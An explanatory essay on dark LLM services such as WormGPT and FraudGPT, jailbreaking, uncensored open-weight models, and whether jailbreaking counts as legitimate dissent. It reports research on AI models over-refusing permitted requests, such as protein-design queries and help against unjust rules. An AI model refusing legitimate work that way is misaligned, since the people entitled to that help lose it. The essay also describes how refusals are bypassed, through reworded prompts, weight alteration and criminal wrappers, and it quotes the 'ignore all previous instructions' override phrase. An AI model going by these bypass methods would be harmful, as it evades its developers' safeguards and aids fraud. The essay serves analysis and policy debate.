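# Dark LLM services and the claim that jailbreaking is legitimate dissent

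## What are dark LLMs, jailbreaks and uncensored models?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that writes replies to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, as do coding assistants. Developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malicious software, and users have looked for ways around the refusals almost since the first chatbots came out. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse under its developer's rules. An *uncensored model* is one trained without refusals, or altered so that it no longer refuses. A *dark LLM* is a chatbot service that its seller markets to criminals as free of restrictions. The best known are WormGPT and FraudGPT, both on sale by July 2023.

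Many people with no criminal purpose, including writers, hobbyists and security researchers, also use jailbreaks and uncensored models because they want a model that does not refuse. Many of them defend the practice as resistance to rules that a private company wrote for everybody. The dispute is about how far criminal use undermines that defence. Much of it depends on where refusals come from, because each way of avoiding them leaves the company with a different amount of control.

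### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A novelist might ask a chatbot for a scene in which a detective examines a murder victim. A fraudster might ask it for a letter, in a supplier's name, telling a firm that the supplier's bank details have changed. If the chatbot declines both requests, any of several mechanisms could have caused the refusals.

The first is training. After its initial training, a model continues whatever text it is given, a scam letter as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it further to reinforce the replies they want and discourage the ones they don't. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, trace jailbreaks to a conflict in this later stage, which requires the same model to satisfy users and to refuse some of them.

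Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then rules that OpenAI can adjust, instructions from businesses that build on the model, instructions from users, and finally defaults that anyone can override. The model should do what businesses and users ask except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", meaning a reply that helps only as far as is safe. The document also says that the models on sale do not yet fully behave as it describes. OpenAI organised the October 2026 edition, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

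By these published standards the novelist has a good complaint. The 2025 edition leaves as many rules as possible open to override, partly to avoid paternalism, and when OpenAI announced an earlier edition it said that people should be able to create "without arbitrary restrictions". So refusing the crime scene is probably an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Refusing the letter is what the policy intends. But OpenAI drew the line between the two. Yu and colleagues needed a definition of harmful output for their experiments, found that no universal standard exists, and used OpenAI's usage policy instead. OpenAI has said that it does not want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level, and gives this as one reason its models follow a ranking of instructions instead of judging what is good for society.

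Hidden instructions are another source of refusals. Many chatbots belong to a business that rents the model from its developer through an API (application programming interface), which lets the business's software send requests to the model and receive replies. Whoever runs the chatbot can put a *system prompt* before the conversation, which is a block of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that tells the model how to behave. A bank's chatbot may decline to discuss murder scenes because the bank told it to discuss only banking. The novelist couldn't tell from the refusal whose decision it was.

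Developers also put filters around the model. These are separate programs, often called classifiers, that inspect what goes in and what comes out and can block either. A test by SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological misuse, shows that filters can hide weaknesses in a model's safety training. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio asked several versions of one OpenAI model for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With the normal safeguards on, every version refused every request. With the biological filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a revised version that refused every request even without the filters. Another version, with neither the filters nor the safety training for biology, refused none. A customer using the finished product would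 have noticed no difference between the first version and its replacement, because the filters blocked the requests that the first version's training had not taught it to refuse.

Finally, the company can act against the account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can block or modify replies and throttle, suspend or terminate a violator's access, according to the usage policy clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*. It advises businesses that rent its models to treat their own repeat offenders the same way. Bans seem to cause criminals some trouble. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of discussions on cybercrime forums, found a lively trade in resold chatbot accounts and the same requests for ways to evade bans that earlier generations of forum users had made about social media.

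Training is the only one of these mechanisms stored in the model itself. The system prompt, filters and account checks are on the host's servers, so they don't apply to a copy of the model running elsewhere.

### Three ways round a refusal

To **jailbreak a hosted model**, a user changes only the wording of a request, generally by adding context that makes it look acceptable. The model stays on the company's servers. The term comes from software security, where it means bypassing a manufacturer's restrictions on a device. Jailbreaking a hosted model takes no special access and, at least in the early years, took little skill. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts from websites and forums, then asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write their own. Participants often succeeded regardless of how much they knew about LLMs.

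The developer can retrain the model, tighten a filter or close the account at any time, and any of these may end a jailbreak that worked the day before. Hughes and colleagues report that early successes on the forums gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024, and that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. This evidence is about ordinary forum users, but skilled attackers may do better, and those who do have little reason to post about it.

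**Altering a model so that it stops refusing** requires an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run privately and change. People remove refusals by changing the weights, either through further training or by suppressing the internal signals associated with refusing. Afterwards any user, whether a novelist or a fraudster, can ask directly instead of wording the request to avoid a refusal.

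Anyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model controls that copy, and the original developer cannot recall it. The best measurements come from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on the main public model-sharing site between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had compressed these and reposted them as 8,164 further versions, mostly in formats that run on consumer hardware. One account that posted 936 of those versions has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models are still in circulation. Production has also become easier. Users published an average of about 89 new originals a month until software that automates the alteration appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

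These counts are approximate, since a language model sorted the search results and no human checked its accuracy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 11,000 uncensored models, counted by a different method. The two estimates are closer than this threefold difference suggests, because the larger total includes compressed and merged versions, which 10a Labs counts separately from originals.

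*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names two benefits of releasing model weights: it decentralises power and makes more safety research possible. It also warns that open models spread irreversibly, and puts them only several months behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had put the gap at less than a year and shrinking. That lag may matter little to a novelist, but Hughes and colleagues report that forum users complain that the models they can run on their own machines are slower and far less useful than hosted ones. Users therefore have to choose between the strongest models, which run on servers where the company can cut off access, and weaker ones that nobody can take away.

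**Using a model that never learned to refuse.** Some models never went through refusal training. For example, GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, was trained only to continue text. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy controls it, as with an altered model, and the developer can only take down its own download page.

Once a model's weights are released, its developer cannot recall it, whether or not the model ever refused requests. The version that refused nothing in SecureBio's test belonged to OpenAI, which never released it and could delete it at any time. Someone who jailbreaks an ordinary open-weight model on a home computer does not need an altered version, and no company can block the jailbreak with an update, because only the user can update the copy on that computer.

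Jailbreaking ChatGPT also differs morally from running GPT-J, even if the user wants the same text from each. Jailbreaking defies a rule that OpenAI set for its own service, whereas someone running GPT-J has no refusal to defy because its makers never trained it to refuse. The language of dissent therefore fits jailbreaking much better.

### What makes an LLM "dark"

Hughes and colleagues describe "Dark AI" services as generally advertised as jailbroken models with the guardrails removed, and sellers often also claim to have retrained them on criminal material. The adverts commonly promise help with *phishing*, which means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to get the recipient to give up a password, pay money or open a malicious file. *Business email compromise* is a related, costlier fraud in which a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier, or takes over a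 real mailbox, to get an employee to make a payment. A standard example is a fraudster's letter about new bank details.

A buyer can't tell from any of this which model is answering the questions. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground marketplaces and forums, identified 14 such services from 2023 and obtained working samples of nine. Three of the other five took payment and sent nothing. The researchers classed three of the nine they sampled as ordinary models behind jailbreak prompts, five as uncensored models, and one as a model with its normal restrictions in place. Even this classification is uncertain, because two of the five "uncensored" services called older OpenAI models through OpenAI's API, and the network traffic of a third included the name of an OpenAI model and a jailbreak setting.

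Several of the products were therefore *wrappers*, services that pass their customers' requests to someone else's model and add their own name and hidden instructions. Many legitimate chatbots work the same way. A service with a sinister name may thus depend on a mainstream company that could shut it off by closing one account, if the company notices. Companies don't always notice such services. Lin and colleagues found that a legitimate chatbot-hosting platform carried a demonstration copy of one criminal service, against the platform's own policy, for the whole period they watched it, from July 2023 to March 2024.

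The sellers have sometimes said this themselves. In a forum post that Hughes and colleagues reproduce in altered form, people presenting themselves as the makers of one much-reported criminal chatbot protested that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J, and that anyone could match it by jailbreaking ChatGPT. They were complaining about their press coverage, so by then they had a reason to play the product down, but the more critical forum members had already reached the same view.

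### The question the misuse raises

Jailbreakers say they are contesting a company's rules. Criminals get past the same rules with the same methods, and sometimes with the same downloaded file. What does this criminal use prove about the jailbreakers' claim?

The fraudster's actions do not make the novelist's scene harmful, and if the company was wrong to refuse the scene, it is still wrong. Nor does the novelist's innocence excuse the fraudster. But a model has to infer each user's purpose from text, and purpose is often the only difference between a legitimate request and a fraudulent one. A letter about changed bank details, for example, is routine correspondence when the real supplier writes it. A rule loose enough never to obstruct the novelist will therefore let some fraud through. Posting a working jailbreak or an altered model is also a separate act from writing a novel, because the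 fraudster can use what the novelist posts.

So the misuse might be a reason against publishing jailbreaking methods but not against jailbreaking in private. How strong a reason it is depends partly on *marginal risk*, the harm a tool adds beyond what its users could already do. For example, a fraudster who can copy an old scam letter gains little from a chatbot that will write a new one.

It also depends on who uses these models and for what, and the available numbers on this are crude. 10a Labs found 1,643 publicly posted applications that build on uncensored models or recommend them. It classed 411, a quarter, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The largest group, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots. Because these figures count applications, they don't show how many people use each one, and a fraudster can use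 a general-purpose chatbot as easily as a novelist can.

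## What is the case for jailbreaking as dissent?

Defenders of jailbreaks and uncensored models usually give several reasons at once. The best-known defence is *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, a developer who makes such models. Hartford appeals to cultural diversity, novels with evil characters, erotic role-play, curiosity and the ownership of his computer. In a 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who often breaks new models within hours of their release, cited transparency, freedom of information, the discovery of dangerous flaws and a dislike of being told no. The seller of WormGPT has used similar language.

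These reasons belong to four separate arguments:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paternalism | Competent adults may take risks that fall on themselves. Many refusals exist only to stop them. | Getting round those refusals is legitimate. |
| Ownership | People decide how to use their own tools. A model that someone owns or pays for is that person's tool. | The user decides what the model answers. |
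| Unaccountable power | Whoever sets speech rules for everyone should answer to them and hear appeals. A few AI companies set such rules and do neither. | Users may resist the rules. |
| Exposure | Companies' rules contain errors, biases and weak points. Breaking the rules reveals them. | Rule-breaking can serve the public. |

Only the paternalism argument depends on objecting to refusals that protect users from themselves. Someone could accept all of those refusals and still think that the owner of a computer should control the models on it, or that no company should write the rules alone. The difference matters when criminals jailbreak models, because an objection to paternalism does not justify defrauding someone else.

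### Refusals that protect the user

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the anti-paternalist view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use power over an adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may warn, advise or plead, but not compel. Mill applied this *harm principle* to the pressure of public opinion as well as to the law. He exempted children, which makes the principle hard to apply to chatbots, since they often can't determine a user's age.

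Gerald Dworkin's 1972 article "Paternalism" supplied the standard definition of the term, which is interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values. So whether a refusal is paternalist depends on the company's reason for it, which users rarely know. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's GPT-4o would not try to diagnose a patient from an uploaded X-ray until Pliny's jailbreak got it to. That restriction was paternalist if OpenAI wanted to stop users from relying on a bad diagnosis, but not if it wanted to avoid lawsuits. Hartford himself notes that refusals protect a company legally, politically and in its public relations, and to the extent that this explains them, they are not paternalist.

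Dworkin also distinguished pure from impure paternalism. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is pure, because it restricts the same people it protects. A ban on making cigarettes is impure, because it restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Dworkin considered the cigarette ban paternalistic, rather than a simple case of preventing harm to others, because smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking, whereas people who breathe a factory's fumes have no such choice.

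Many refusals are examples of impure paternalism. Suppose a company's chatbot refuses to discuss extreme diets with anyone because some users have eating disorders. The company is restricting all its users to protect a few, who could have chosen not to ask. Mill's followers can object to that, but they can't object in the same way when the chatbot refuses to write a letter announcing false bank details, because the firm that receives the letter never chose to take part.

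Joel Feinberg made the idea of harm more precise in *Harm to Others* (1984). In the sense relevant to Mill's principle, one person harms another by setting back their interests and wronging them. Someone who freely accepts a risk is not wronged if it turns out badly. An adult who enjoys erotic role-play with a chatbot therefore harms nobody in this sense, even if the hobby proves bad for them.

The hardest case for this argument is suicide. In 2023 the technology news site 404 Media reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was funding Hartford's work, under a headline about an AI that would tell people how to kill themselves. Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) offers a middle position between refusing everybody and refusing nobody. It accepts what Feinberg called soft paternalism, which means stopping people from harming themselves when their choice is not substantially voluntary,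 or for long enough to find out whether it is. Mill had similarly allowed a bystander to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there were no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. A person in a suicidal crisis may not be choosing freely, so Feinberg's position would support a chatbot that interrupts, asks questions and points to help, but it gives much less support to one that always refuses to discuss poisons with crime writers.

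A more general difficulty is that a refusal is a weak form of interference. Feinberg was writing about criminal law. A company that declines to generate a story leaves the novelist free to write it, and the novelist agreed to the company's terms when opening the account. Dworkin's later, broader definition in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* includes omissions that interfere with a person's autonomy without consent, so a refusal could qualify. But unless the user has no alternative, a refusal seems closer to bad service than to oppression.

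### Who controls the tool

Hartford's most quoted line is "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares an AI model with a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, none of which restricts how its owner uses it. The comparison works well for an open-weight model on a home computer.

The ownership argument works badly for ChatGPT, because a subscriber buys access to a service that runs on OpenAI's terms, not the right to change it. Hartford doesn't claim otherwise, and he calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. His essay therefore defends uncensored models and offers little to people who jailbreak hosted ones. The argument is strongest for models that people run themselves, but the language of dissent fits that case worst.

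Hartford also makes a practical version of the argument, which he calls composability. He argues that a church, a political party or a research group that wants a model with its own values needs to start with one that doesn't have somebody else's values trained into it. Each group would then add its own rules to the uncensored model, so there would be many sets of rules instead of one. His own method shows how hard it is to make a neutral model, because he removed answers he considered biased as well as refusals. One reader asked in the comments how he could identify bias, and whether he wouldn't simply be substituting his own.

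Ownership also justifies less than it appears to. Owning a lighter doesn't entitle anyone to burn down a neighbour's shed, and Hartford agrees that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output. But he also published his models for strangers to download, and owning a tool doesn't settle whether one should distribute copies of it.

Mill discussed a similar problem, the sale of poisons, in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He thought the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but that a ban would wrong the people who buy it for innocent purposes. He was willing to require warning labels and a register of each buyer's name, address and stated purpose, which would deter poisoners without stopping anyone else. A public download page for an uncensored model usually has no comparable register. Mill's principle therefore supports the novelist's access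 to such a model, but it doesn't show that access should be anonymous.

In a later post, Hartford published a rebuttal of his essay that he had asked GPT-4 to write. It included the objection that people might use uncensored models to do harm. He thought both sides had some validity but that his own argument was stronger.

### Rules from a few companies

The argument about unaccountable power is that people increasingly read, write and look things up through a handful of chatbots, so whoever decides what these chatbots refuse has some influence over what millions of people can easily say or learn. Hartford makes a cultural version of this argument. He thinks ChatGPT reflects American popular culture, American law and a progressive political bias, though he offers no measurements of the bias. He thinks Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims should each have their own model.

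He does describe a mechanism that makes the complaint more serious. Many open models of 2023 learned to converse from examples generated by ChatGPT. Those examples included refusals, so the new models learned to refuse as well. OpenAI's decisions about its own product thus shaped models that other people built and ran on their own machines, whether or not they wanted this.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and could concentrate power in unsustainable ways. He was writing about proposed laws, not jailbreaks, so a reader could accept his whole argument and conclude only that open-weight models should stay legal.

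The argument as a whole has the same gap. Even if the companies' rules lack legitimacy, it doesn't follow that users may break them. No voter approved a restaurant's dress code either, and a diner who dislikes it can eat elsewhere. So the argument depends heavily on how easily a user can switch to another model. 10a Labs counted thousands of uncensored models. Their availability weakens the excuse for jailbreaking a hosted model but doesn't remove it, because they are poorer substitutes.

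OpenAI has partly answered the complaint by publishing its rules, so outsiders can criticise them. But publishing the rules doesn't give outsiders a vote on them, and a user can't learn from them why a particular request failed.

### Breaking rules to show where they fail

Pliny describes posting jailbreaks as public *red teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and told VentureBeat that it is a public service that helps AI companies do their job. This argument has some merit, because companies have reasons to overstate how well their safeguards work, and a working jailbreak is strong evidence that those safeguards can fail.

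Jailbreaks can expose two different faults, however. A jailbreak that gets GPT-4o to discuss an X-ray shows that OpenAI was withholding a useful ability, which supports looser rules. But if a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make methamphetamine, a safeguard most people would want has failed, and that could just as well be a reason for stricter rules.

Pliny's account of the benefits isn't entirely consistent. In the same interview, Pliny defended red teaming as the best chance of finding and patching harmful vulnerabilities, called guardrails "relatively fruitless endeavors", and said that no company had fully patched any of Pliny's jailbreaks. If that is right, publishing a jailbreak mostly shows the public that safeguards are weak, while giving everyone, including fraudsters, a method that still works after a few changes. Reporting it privately to the company, as SecureBio did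 with OpenAI, would convey the same information at less risk.

Pliny and a collaborator known as John V answer that private reports leave everyone except the company ignorant. According to the show notes for *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Pliny sat out Anthropic's $30,000 bounty for jailbreaks, partly over a demand that the company make the resulting data public. The hosts summarise the pair's view this way: guardrails are "security theater", and real safety work happens in the physical world. The demand for open data is reasonable, since other researchers could learn from the data. But a company or researcher could publish what a test found, and how often the safeguards failed, without publishing a prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

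### How often models refuse harmless requests

Recent tests suggest that over-refusal is rare for some kinds of request and very common for others. If it were rare for all of them, most of this would be a dispute about principle with few people affected.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives the most recent refusal figures across several kinds of request. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, once each. Of these, 5,914 were benign, mostly from public tests of over-refusal. Two AI judges from companies other than the model's own classified each reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges agreed. On XSTest, an older set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8%. On FalseReject, a newer set of requests that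 look toxic, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

The low figures probably reflect the age of XSTest, which developers have had years to train against. The high ones come from prompts that researchers wrote to provoke refusals. Neither set of figures measures how often a chatbot refuses ordinary people in daily use. The judges also made some mistakes. When one of the paper's authors labelled 100 replies by hand, most of the disagreements were over replies that the judges had labelled as refusals and the author had labelled as answers.

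Models can refuse specialists much more often than general users. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with computational protein design, a method used in drug development. The requests came in sets of three, each posing the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from the most tightly regulated organisms and toxins. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models given identical prompts. In a smaller run that included 12 of the ordinary-protein requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused those requests 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time.

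Models don't seem to need to be this strict to be safe. Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate for the ordinary proteins from its refusal rate for the most dangerous group, so a model that refused every request in the dangerous group and none in the ordinary one would score 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, and also refused all 15 separate prompts designed to be plainly harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dangerous requests. The score is an imperfect guide, because it goes up when a model refuses requests in the most dangerous group, and even those had a legitimate research purpose. Three of the 19 models were too permissive, refusing only about 1% of the plainly harmful prompts.

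Biologists have a real grievance, because a precaution against other people hinders their work. But this isn't paternalism, since the refusals are meant to protect third parties from biological weapons. Refusal rates also range from almost nothing to almost everything across models, which bears on the complaint about unaccountable power. A researcher turned away by one company can probably get an answer from another, so no single company sets the rules for everyone. However, such wide variation is hard to explain as careful judgement about risk.

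Existing tests measure whether models refuse safe requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026), by the philosophers Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, comes closer to the political complaint by testing whether models will help people get round rules that don't deserve obedience. They used an AI model to write 1,290 cases, such as a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. In most cases, the rule came from an illegitimate authority, was unjust or absurd, worked unfairly in practice, or admitted a justified exception. A control group had fair rules. An automated check removed any case where a reasonable person could have defended the supposedly bad rule.

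Across 18 model configurations, the models gave no usable help in 75.4% of the cases with bad rules. The rate was still 59.6% in the cases that didn't call for dangerous knowledge. The models could often identify the problem, since they discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of their replies. Grok 4 refused less, helping in 58% of the cases with bad rules, but it also helped in a third of the cases where the rule was fair.

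The headline figure overstates what most people would call refusal. Pattison and colleagues counted deflections as refusals, including replies that offered sympathy or pointed the user to legal channels. For a tenant in dispute with a landlord, a legal channel may be the best advice. They also presented the injustice in each case as fact, whereas a real chatbot gets one side of the story from a stranger who may be mistaken or lying. Some caution about helping people break rules is therefore reasonable, though it hardly justifies not helping the journalist.

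Their explanation of why this matters is probably the best scholarly support for the argument about unaccountable power, although they don't defend jailbreaking. People used to share advice on getting around unfair rules in public forums, where others could find it later. If they ask chatbots instead, and the chatbots decline to answer, the public stock of advice stops growing, even if no company intends that.

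### Why people jailbreak

Even if jailbreaking can be legitimate dissent, most jailbreakers may not be dissenting. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) provides the best evidence on their motives. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They avoided the word "jailbreak", which many users wouldn't recognise, and asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and whether the person had then tried to make it comply.

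In total, 231 people had tried to get past a refusal, 117 of them several times. That is 28% of those who seem to have answered the question, or about a quarter of the full sample. It is also roughly two-thirds of the people who had ever met a refusal, so trying to get past one looks like the normal reaction. But the definition is broad enough to include failed attempts and people who merely rephrased a request that the chatbot had misunderstood.

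The reasons split almost evenly between entertainment (121 people), exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits (129), and looking for specific information (120), with 103 people giving more than one reason. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this and suggest "exploring a new technology". Technology researcher Jenna Burrell similarly told Fortune (2023) in April 2023 that much of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior", which the magazine traced back to people who tricked the telephone network in the 1950s.

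Dissent ordinarily involves disagreeing with a rule and letting somebody know, so play doesn't qualify. Exploring a chatbot's limits might lead to dissent if the explorer reported what they found. Someone who gets around a refusal to obtain information may well think the refusal was wrong, but evading a rule in private doesn't challenge it, and is even further from civil disobedience. Pliny, who breaks the rules in public and argues against them, comes much closer.

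The survey can't show how many people jailbreak in protest, because Grosse and Ebert did not offer protest as an answer. Two people added their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other knew that the chatbot had misread the request and felt they were "doing nothing wrong". Both seem to have been responding to over-refusal, and neither mentioned a political aim.

Jailbreakers may not need a motive of dissent to be justified. If it is wrong to stop adults from reading a certain book, then a person who reads it for fun is as entitled to it as a person who reads it to defy the censor. The arguments from paternalism and ownership likewise don't depend on anyone's motives. But the survey does undermine the description of ordinary jailbreaking as resistance.

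Some academic writers describe jailbreaking as dissent in a looser sense. In *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, Keturakis (2026) treats jailbreaks as a creative form of resistance to algorithms, in which people recover some freedom by using a technology for something its makers did not intend. One of his comparisons is an artist who goes through a supermarket's self-checkout, buys nothing and gets a receipt to prove it. This helps explain the appeal of jailbreaking, but it is a claim about art, and Keturakis also looks for ways to protect models against jailbreaks.

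The clearest civic use of jailbreaking is on social media. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) argue in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* that ordinary users can expose automated propaganda accounts by replying with an order to drop their instructions and do something harmless. Their example is a widely shared screenshot in which an account that had been posting Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine replies with a cupcake recipe. They call this a nonviolent form of peace building. The user suppresses nobody's speech, everyone can see the result, and a human who receives the message by mistake is only confused.

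Getting a propaganda bot to post a cupcake recipe is public, has a political purpose and harms nobody, so it fits the idea of dissent better than almost anything else that people call jailbreaking. Unlike the usual kind, it overrides the instructions of whoever runs the account rather than the developer's rules, which don't forbid cupcake recipes. The AI company would presumably be glad to see the propagandist exposed. A right to do this wouldn't include a right to get past a company's own refusals.

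Day and colleagues offer an argument but no data, and nobody has verified the screenshot. They accept that the tactic can't replace action by platforms and governments. They also say it could backfire as models get better at resisting such orders, because a bot that ignores the request for a recipe will look human.

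## What was sold as WormGPT and FraudGPT, and what lies behind such services now?

Some sellers of dark LLMs talk much like the people who defend uncensored models. The maker of WormGPT advertised it in the early summer of 2023 as a chatbot for illegal work, then told the press that it was merely uncensored. How he and later sellers built their services matters to the jailbreakers' defence, because a service may rely on a published jailbreak or a freely released model.

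### WormGPT, June to August 2023

In June 2023 a user named "Last" began selling access to WormGPT on HackForums, an English-language forum with a busy market in cybercrime tools. Last presented it as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff", and said it could do anything "blackhat", hackers' slang for criminal. *WormGPT and FraudGPT*, an analysis by the security company LevelBlue, gives the price as €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year. On 14 July Last advertised again on Exploit, a forum popular with Russian-speaking criminals. This time he offered a second version to annual subscribers and a private build for €5,000.

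According to the security company SOCRadar, Last told a potential buyer on the forum that WormGPT used GPT-J, a model then two years old, with extra training data focused on malware. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes the choice as a response to better safeguards. Earlier sellers had wrapped ChatGPT in instructions that tricked it into answering. When this became less effective, criminals began downloading GPT-J, which had a licence that allowed almost any use and had not been trained to refuse requests.

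No outsider seems to have confirmed any of this. LevelBlue had no copy of WormGPT to test and couldn't rule out that Last had faked the screenshots in the adverts. But GPT-J was an unimpressive model by mid-2023, and a seller lying about the base model would probably have named a better one.

WormGPT quickly drew press attention, and more than a hundred outlets covered it, by SOCRadar's count. In July the security company SlashNext got WormGPT to write a business email compromise message urging an employee to pay a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, then traced Last's accounts to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, who agreed to talk.

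KrebsOnSecurity (2023), Krebs's news site, published the interview on 8 August. The programmer said that about 200 customers had paid, that other people had done around two-thirds of the work, and that he ran WormGPT to help the community rather than for money. At the listed prices, 200 customers would have paid a total of €12,000 to €20,000 for one month each, or €110,000 for a year each.

His main defence was that anyone who tested WormGPT would find it no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, though he also boasted about the size of its dataset. LevelBlue had reached a similar view. Its analyst took requests from Last's adverts and from SlashNext's test, reworded them to look innocent, and got ChatGPT to produce a comparable script and a usable email. The test compared ChatGPT with published samples rather than with WormGPT itself, but the result fits what the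 maker said.

He also objected to the word "blackhat". At the end of July, WormGPT's Telegram channel had announced "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" and explained that its old name, "blackhatgpt", was a joke. In the interview he listed legitimate uses such as fixing security flaws on his own website, setting up firewalls and doing mathematics, and said that a few researchers used WormGPT for whitehat work.

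He then said his uncensored chatbot would no longer discuss murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, financial crime or ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He was also trying to block requests for business email compromise messages. He said WormGPT would still write them, but that they would mostly be incomplete.

There are good reasons to doubt the conversion. Malware in general wasn't on the list, and in late July, while the Telegram channel was carrying complaints about the press coverage, Last told a forum member that malware written by WormGPT would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs. He had also spent months selling a program that steals data and records keystrokes. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the original sales thread had disappeared by August, and that Last now advertised WormGPT as a privacy-focused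 alternative to ChatGPT "Without Limits", although by his own account it now had limits.

Like Hartford, Last held that users are responsible for what they do with the output, and he had launched WormGPT with a disclaimer to that effect. But Hartford never advertised his models for crime, and a bad argument from Last doesn't make Hartford's wrong. The resemblance does mean that an outsider can learn very little about what a product is for from the word "uncensored". The wording of Last's first advert and the forum where he posted it are much better evidence.

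The list of barred subjects is also awkward for the dissenters. WormGPT's customers had paid for a chatbot with no rules, but within about two months its seller alone was deciding what they could ask, and they had no way to appeal. Even he found some refusals necessary, or at least good for his reputation.

According to SOCRadar, he closed WormGPT on the day the interview appeared, with a forum message that distanced the makers from how people had used it.

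### FraudGPT and its sales figures

By 22 July 2023, while WormGPT was in the news, another seller was advertising FraudGPT on several dark web markets and Telegram channels. The seller described it as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT that could write undetectable malware, build phishing pages, find leaks and teach hacking. A demonstration video showed it producing a fake bank page and scam text messages.

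LevelBlue found that prices varied between markets, from $90 to $200 for a monthly subscription and from $800 to $1,700 for a yearly one, although the sellers all used the same nickname. The variation might be due to the markets' rules, the seller's greed, or an impostor copying the adverts, but LevelBlue couldn't tell which.

The seller also claimed thousands of proven sales. Nobody has verified the claim, and it looks doubtful. WormGPT had more publicity and about a month's head start, yet its maker, who could have inflated the number, reported only roughly 200 paying customers. Sellers on these markets have a reason to exaggerate, since buyers who can't test a product will look at how many others have bought it.

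FraudGPT has outlasted WormGPT as a product name, but the current product may not be the original, and it is unclear whether the 2023 seller has anything to do with it. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by the security company Rapid7, describes the current version as a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. According to Rapid7, most buyers use it for the ordinary steps of a fraud, such as collecting details about targets and writing scripts, rather than to engineer complex malware.

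### How WormGPT became a brand

After the original WormGPT closed, other sellers took its name. Information Security Buzz, a trade news site, wrote that WormGPT became "less of a tool and more of a brand". Rapid7 compares the name to a trademark that has become the generic word for a type of product, and reports that the modern variants share no code with the original.

Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, supplied the best early evidence of what these variants were. He got access to two of them, which different users had advertised on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace, in October 2024 and February 2025. One had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 subscribers, but following a channel is free, so that number is weak evidence of sales. Both chatbots wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code when he asked.

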